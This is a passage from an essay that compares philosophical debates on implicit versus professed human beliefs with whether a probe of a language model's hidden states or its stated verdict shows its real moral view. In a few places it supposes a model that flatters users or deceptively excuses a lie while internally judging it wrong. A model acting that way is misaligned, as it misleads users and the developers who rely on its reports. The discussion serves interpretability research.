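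Philosophers have argued about the same problem in people. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes an invented white philosophy professor, Juliet, who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet her Black students never look bright to her, their insightful comments surprise her, and her bias affects her grading. Juliet may know all this about herself, so she need not be lying or deceiving herself, but it is still unclear whether she believes what she argues.

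### Judgment or reaction?

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler tie belief to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument, so on their view Juliet believes what she concludes when she thinks the question through. Zimmerman points out that if someone absent-mindedly takes rubbish to where the bin used to be, we don't call him ignorant or try to persuade him that the bin has moved. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, calls this kind of position intellectualism and says its main appeal is that beliefs seem to be intelligent states, and only speech and conscious thought seem sophisticated enough to qualify.

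Gendler calls whatever drives Juliet's reactions an alief, a bundle of associated images, feelings and urges to act that something in a person's surroundings or mind sets off. The main example in Gendler (2007), *Alief and Belief*, is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet beyond the rim of the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe that it will hold them, or they would not step onto it, but some cling to the sides because they "alieve" that they are in danger. In another example, Gendler searched her bag for her wallet to put away some borrowed cash, while fully aware that she had borrowed the cash because her wallet was at home. On this account, Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs, which don't contradict each other because they are different kinds of state.

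*Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs* (2016) supports a similar division. It argues that a belief must be sensitive to logical form, such as the difference "not" makes to a thought, and that implicit attitudes seem to lack this sensitivity. In *Resisting Aliefs*, Kwong (2012) replies to Gendler that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of the cases.

Schwitzgebel objects that the line between judgment and habit is not so sharp. Habits respond to evidence, so someone who starts parking in a new place may soon walk the right way without thinking. Considered judgments sometimes resist evidence. Juliet might be slow to give up her egalitarianism if the evidence changed, because it is tied to her politics. Reflection can also distort a report. Fazio describes a 1993 experiment in which people who had just explained the reasons for an attitude then reported one that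 fitted those reasons. The effect was larger among people whose attitudes came to mind slowly.

David Hunter takes the opposite view from Zimmerman and Gendler. He holds that believing something means being disposed to act and react as if it were true, so a person can have a belief that she rejects. On this view, Juliet believes that Black people are less intelligent. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal, since students and colleagues have to deal with Juliet's reactions and seldom hear her arguments. But sincerely rejecting a claim is also a way of reacting to it, so Juliet is not fully disposed to act and react as if the claim were true.

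Two other answers let Juliet have both beliefs. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that confidence can shift with context, so she may believe in equality during a debate and doubt it in front of a class. Schwitzgebel objects that she can have both attitudes at once, as when she undervalues a Black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* defends the shifting view against such criticisms and describes two mechanisms that could cause the shifts. Brie Gertler thinks people like Juliet hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. Schwitzgebel thinks this description is confusing until someone explains in what ways Juliet does and doesn't act like an egalitarian, and that the explanation is then enough by itself.

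Schwitzgebel holds that Juliet is in between believing and not believing. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. It is stable enough for a child who wants to play games but not for a friend who needs to print a dissertation, and a careful description includes when it crashes.

None of these positions automatically favours a probe. The evidence against Juliet's sincere judgment is a long record of what she does and feels. A probe's reading of "wrong" is not behaviour, so Hunter and Schwitzgebel would have reason to count it only if the internal state behind it also affected how the model reasons or acts.

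### One attitude on its way to an answer

Russell Fazio, whose idea of an attitude as a link in memory led to evaluative priming, thinks two measures can disagree even when a person has only one attitude. Answers to a questionnaire are verbal behaviour, which comes "downstream" of the attitude and can reflect other influences too.

Olson and Fazio (2009), in *Implicit and Explicit Measures of Attitudes*, explain when those influences matter. An attitude that comes to mind automatically is the starting point for a response. It largely determines the response unless the person has both a motive to respond differently and the opportunity to do so, which includes time and mental energy. In a 1995 experiment, participants judged the quality of studies on whether the death penalty deters crime. Participants who had repeatedly expressed their own view beforehand, which makes an attitude come to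 mind more readily, favoured studies that agreed with it. This bias disappeared if they expected the researchers to publish their judgments and compare them with those of experts.

A study of college roommates suggests that automatic attitudes can predict behaviour when people lack the opportunity to correct themselves. Researchers used a priming task to measure the racial attitudes of white students whom the university had randomly paired with Black roommates. The pairs stayed together for between 24 and 252 days, and they lasted longer when the white student's automatic attitude was more positive. Students' motivation to control prejudice made no difference, perhaps because nobody can monitor their own behaviour all day in a shared room. Priming scores are often unreliable, so this result needs support from other studies.

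Influences that act after the middle layer a probe reads do not always distort the model's answer, so Fazio's account does not necessarily favour the probe. Olson and Fazio distinguish two motives for controlling prejudice. One is concern for fairness, which leads people to correct negative reactions to Black people. The other is a wish to avoid disputes, which leads people to correct both positive and negative reactions. When the motive is fairness, the corrected answer expresses something the person values.

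Suppose Maya's first reaction to her own lie is that lying is wrong. She then thinks about the year her friend spent on his novel and decides the lie was kind. Few people would say that her first reaction is her real view and her conclusion is a cover. A model's later layers could similarly add a relevant consideration, such as the friend's feelings, or they could merely adjust the answer to please the user. We can't tell which happened from the probe's position in the network.

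Fazio also thinks that people have no stored attitude to some things and have to construct one when asked. If a model has no settled evaluation of kind lies, its verdict and the probe's reading may both depend on how the question describes this particular lie.

### Are implicit attitudes traits or passing states?

In *What is an Attitude?*, the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that attitudes are traits, like courage or honesty. A trait is a broad tendency to think and act in certain ways, and it depends on many mental states, including beliefs, emotions and associations. If someone sincerely thinks he is brave but behaves like a coward, we conclude that he is wrong about himself, not that he has a separate "implicit cowardice". Machery concludes that "implicit" and "explicit" describe ways of measuring attitudes, not kinds of attitude. An indirect test picks up one or a few of the states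 behind the trait, which would explain why it predicts behaviour poorly.

Machery (2021), in *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research*, is pessimistic about indirect measures because of their weak record on validity, reliability, prediction and causation. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva, in *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical "Anomalies"?*, agree that the evidence doesn't support a separate, unconscious attitude. But they treat an IAT response as behaviour that depends on whatever information is active in memory at that moment, which would explain the low retest correlations.

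Their best evidence is a 2008 study in which the IAT included background cues related to the things people were evaluating. With those cues, the scores were about as stable as one would expect of a trait. This suggests that people differ consistently within one kind of situation, even if the differences don't carry over to another. Gawronski and colleagues also dispute the argument from causation. They see IAT responses and discrimination as two kinds of behaviour that may share a cause, so there is no reason to expect that changing one will change the other.

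Machery answered in 2022 that few everyday situations resemble an IAT, so scores that depend on the situation may reveal little about ordinary life. In *Assessing the Implicit Bias Research Programme*, Spaulding calls this the most pressing worry about the research. As a possible solution, Spaulding suggests a theory that treats a trait as the distribution of a person's momentary states. For example, an extrovert may be quiet at some events, but her average level of extroversion hardly changes from week to week.

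Sripada (2022), in *Whether implicit attitudes exist is one question*, separates whether implicit attitudes exist from how well a task measures differences between people. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and are slower when the word "red" appears in green ink. Nearly everyone shows this effect in every session, but how people rank by the size of their effect changes between sessions. The task is therefore good evidence that people read automatically, but a poor guide to who does so most strongly. Sripada thinks the same is true of the race IAT.

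Neither side of the exchange supports treating one IAT score as a person's real attitude. Machery would need evidence of a broad tendency, and Gawronski and colleagues would apply the score only to similar situations. Likewise, a probe's reading for Maya's lie describes the state the model computed for one text. A claim about the model's values is more like a claim about a trait, so a researcher would need readings and verdicts from many kinds of conversation to support it.

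### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when researchers may treat something inside a model as a belief. Economists can find out what a person thinks is likely by offering bets, but a model can't receive the winnings and may not care about them, so Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking at hidden states. They were writing about models that behaved almost entirely through text, and models that now work as agents provide much more behaviour to study. Their four conditions for treating a representation as a belief, which can be met to different degrees, are still a useful test of a probe.

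Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where researchers know the answer and expect the model to know it too. Herrmann and Levinstein leave out contested claims such as "humans have free will". A moral test set could include returning a lost wallet or torturing someone for fun, but not Maya's lie, which is also contested.

Even a probe's high accuracy can be misleading. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. They warn that on any usable set of facts, truth will coincide with other properties, such as being both true and widely believed. Moral test sets have this problem because researchers choose clear cases that people agree about, so the acts that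 count as wrong are also ones that most people condemn.

Coherent readings fit together logically and stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. If a probe gives "Maya's lie was wrong" a probability of 0.8, it should give "Maya's lie was not wrong" about 0.2 and "Maya's lie was wrong and the novel was dull" no more than 0.8. A probe that scores "Maya did not lie to her friend" as badly as "Maya lied to her friend" is probably detecting an association with lying rather than a judgment of what happened.

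Researchers can test coherence without knowing whether the lie was wrong, so it is especially useful for contested cases. But moral consistency also requires similar verdicts on acts that are alike in every relevant respect. Changing Maya's name should not affect the score, but people disagree about whether it matters that her friend asked for an honest opinion. If the score changes with that detail, the change could show either incoherence or moral discernment.

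Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. If a probe trained on theft and violence also worked for broken promises and cruel remarks, a researcher would have some reason to extend it to kind lies. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity even for simple facts, because the direction that represents truth seems to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities. A lack of uniformity in morality need not be a defect, because a model could represent dishonesty, harm and unfairness separately and combine them only when it answers. It would then have no single representation of wrongness for a probe to find.

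To meet the use requirement, the model must rely on the representation as a person relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If a researcher pushes the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, the model was probably using that representation. The removal and steering experiments described earlier are meant to produce the same kind of evidence.

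The umbrella test works partly because the newspaper is clearly a worse answer. If a similar push changed the model's verdict on Maya's lie from "acceptable" to "wrong", we could not call the new answer worse without taking a side on kind lies. A model can also use a belief without giving an answer that matches it, since a deceptive model would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest one. It could therefore rely on an assessment that the lie was wrong while composing an answer that excuses it.

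### What is missing in a contested moral case

If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and a probe favours Canberra, an atlas shows that the answer is wrong and the probe is right. No such source exists for Maya's lie. A survey would show how many people condemn it, but the majority could be mistaken. There may be a correct answer, but people would have to argue for it, and they would be arguing about the same question on which the probe and the verdict disagree.

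Nothing independent fixes the border between "wrong" and "acceptable" either. A moral probe's zero depends on whose judgments its builder chose, unlike the zero on a Celsius thermometer, which is set by the freezing point of water. If one group of labellers condemns nearly all lies and another excuses those that spare someone's feelings, probes built on their labels could put Maya's lie on opposite sides of zero.

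Confidence is also harder to assess. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing probes on claims that a model could not know, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A good probe should give an uncertain reading on such claims. But a person can hold a firm, well-reasoned view on kind lies even if others reject it, so a confident reading or verdict on Maya's lie is not evidence of a fault.

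### What would favour the probe, the verdict or neither?

Schwitzgebel's short answer to whether Juliet believes in racial equality depends on the purpose of the question. Someone who wants to know which side she will take in a debate can say that she does. A Black student who is deciding whether to take her class should hear that she doesn't. *two roles for belief attribution* (2017) adds that when one state doesn't fill all the roles we expect a belief to play, we have to change some of our usual ways of talking about beliefs. For a model, the choice between the probe and the verdict likewise depends on what someone wants to know.

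If a developer wants to predict whether a writing assistant will flatter hopeful novelists, the better measure is whichever predicts those replies more accurately. The developer doesn't have to decide which one is the model's real view. A record of the assistant's past replies to novelists may predict them better than either measure.

When the aim is to hold a model to what it said, the stated verdict is the better measure. Suppose Maya asks a chatbot whether she may falsely tell her friend that she loved the book, and it says yes. If it later scolds her for the lie, she can fairly object that it approved. A probe reading of "wrong" from the first conversation wouldn't excuse the reversal, just as a person's private reluctance doesn't cancel a promise. The reading could still warn a developer that the model may not stand by its answer. But if the verdict changes whenever Maya rewords her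 question, the model has no settled answer to be held to.

Learning a model's values requires more evidence than either of the other aims. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* argues that we should care most about how a person generally acts and reacts, and should use the word "belief" accordingly. This is a choice about what deserves attention, and someone who cares more about a model's reasoned conclusions could choose differently. Anyone who accepts the paper's view has to check whether both the probe and the verdict fit the model's wider behavior.

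The evidence would favour the probe if its readings met the four conditions as far as a moral case allows, if the verdict became more lenient when the user hoped for approval while the reading stayed the same, and if the model avoided telling kind lies when nobody had asked for its opinion of them. "Acceptable" would then look like an answer given to avoid a dispute.

Other findings would suggest that the verdict is the model's real view. The model might give the same verdict under many wordings, offer advice and act in line with it, and withdraw it for a good reason, such as learning that the friend is about to spend his savings on printing the novel. If the probe returned "wrong" for every story containing a lie, whatever the circumstances, its reading would resemble the fear of a visitor on the glass walkway who knows that it is safe.

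The results could also be mixed. A model might call kind lies acceptable, refuse to tell them, and advise only some users against them. As with Juliet, the most accurate report would describe what the model does in each situation, without naming either "wrong" or "acceptable" as its real view.
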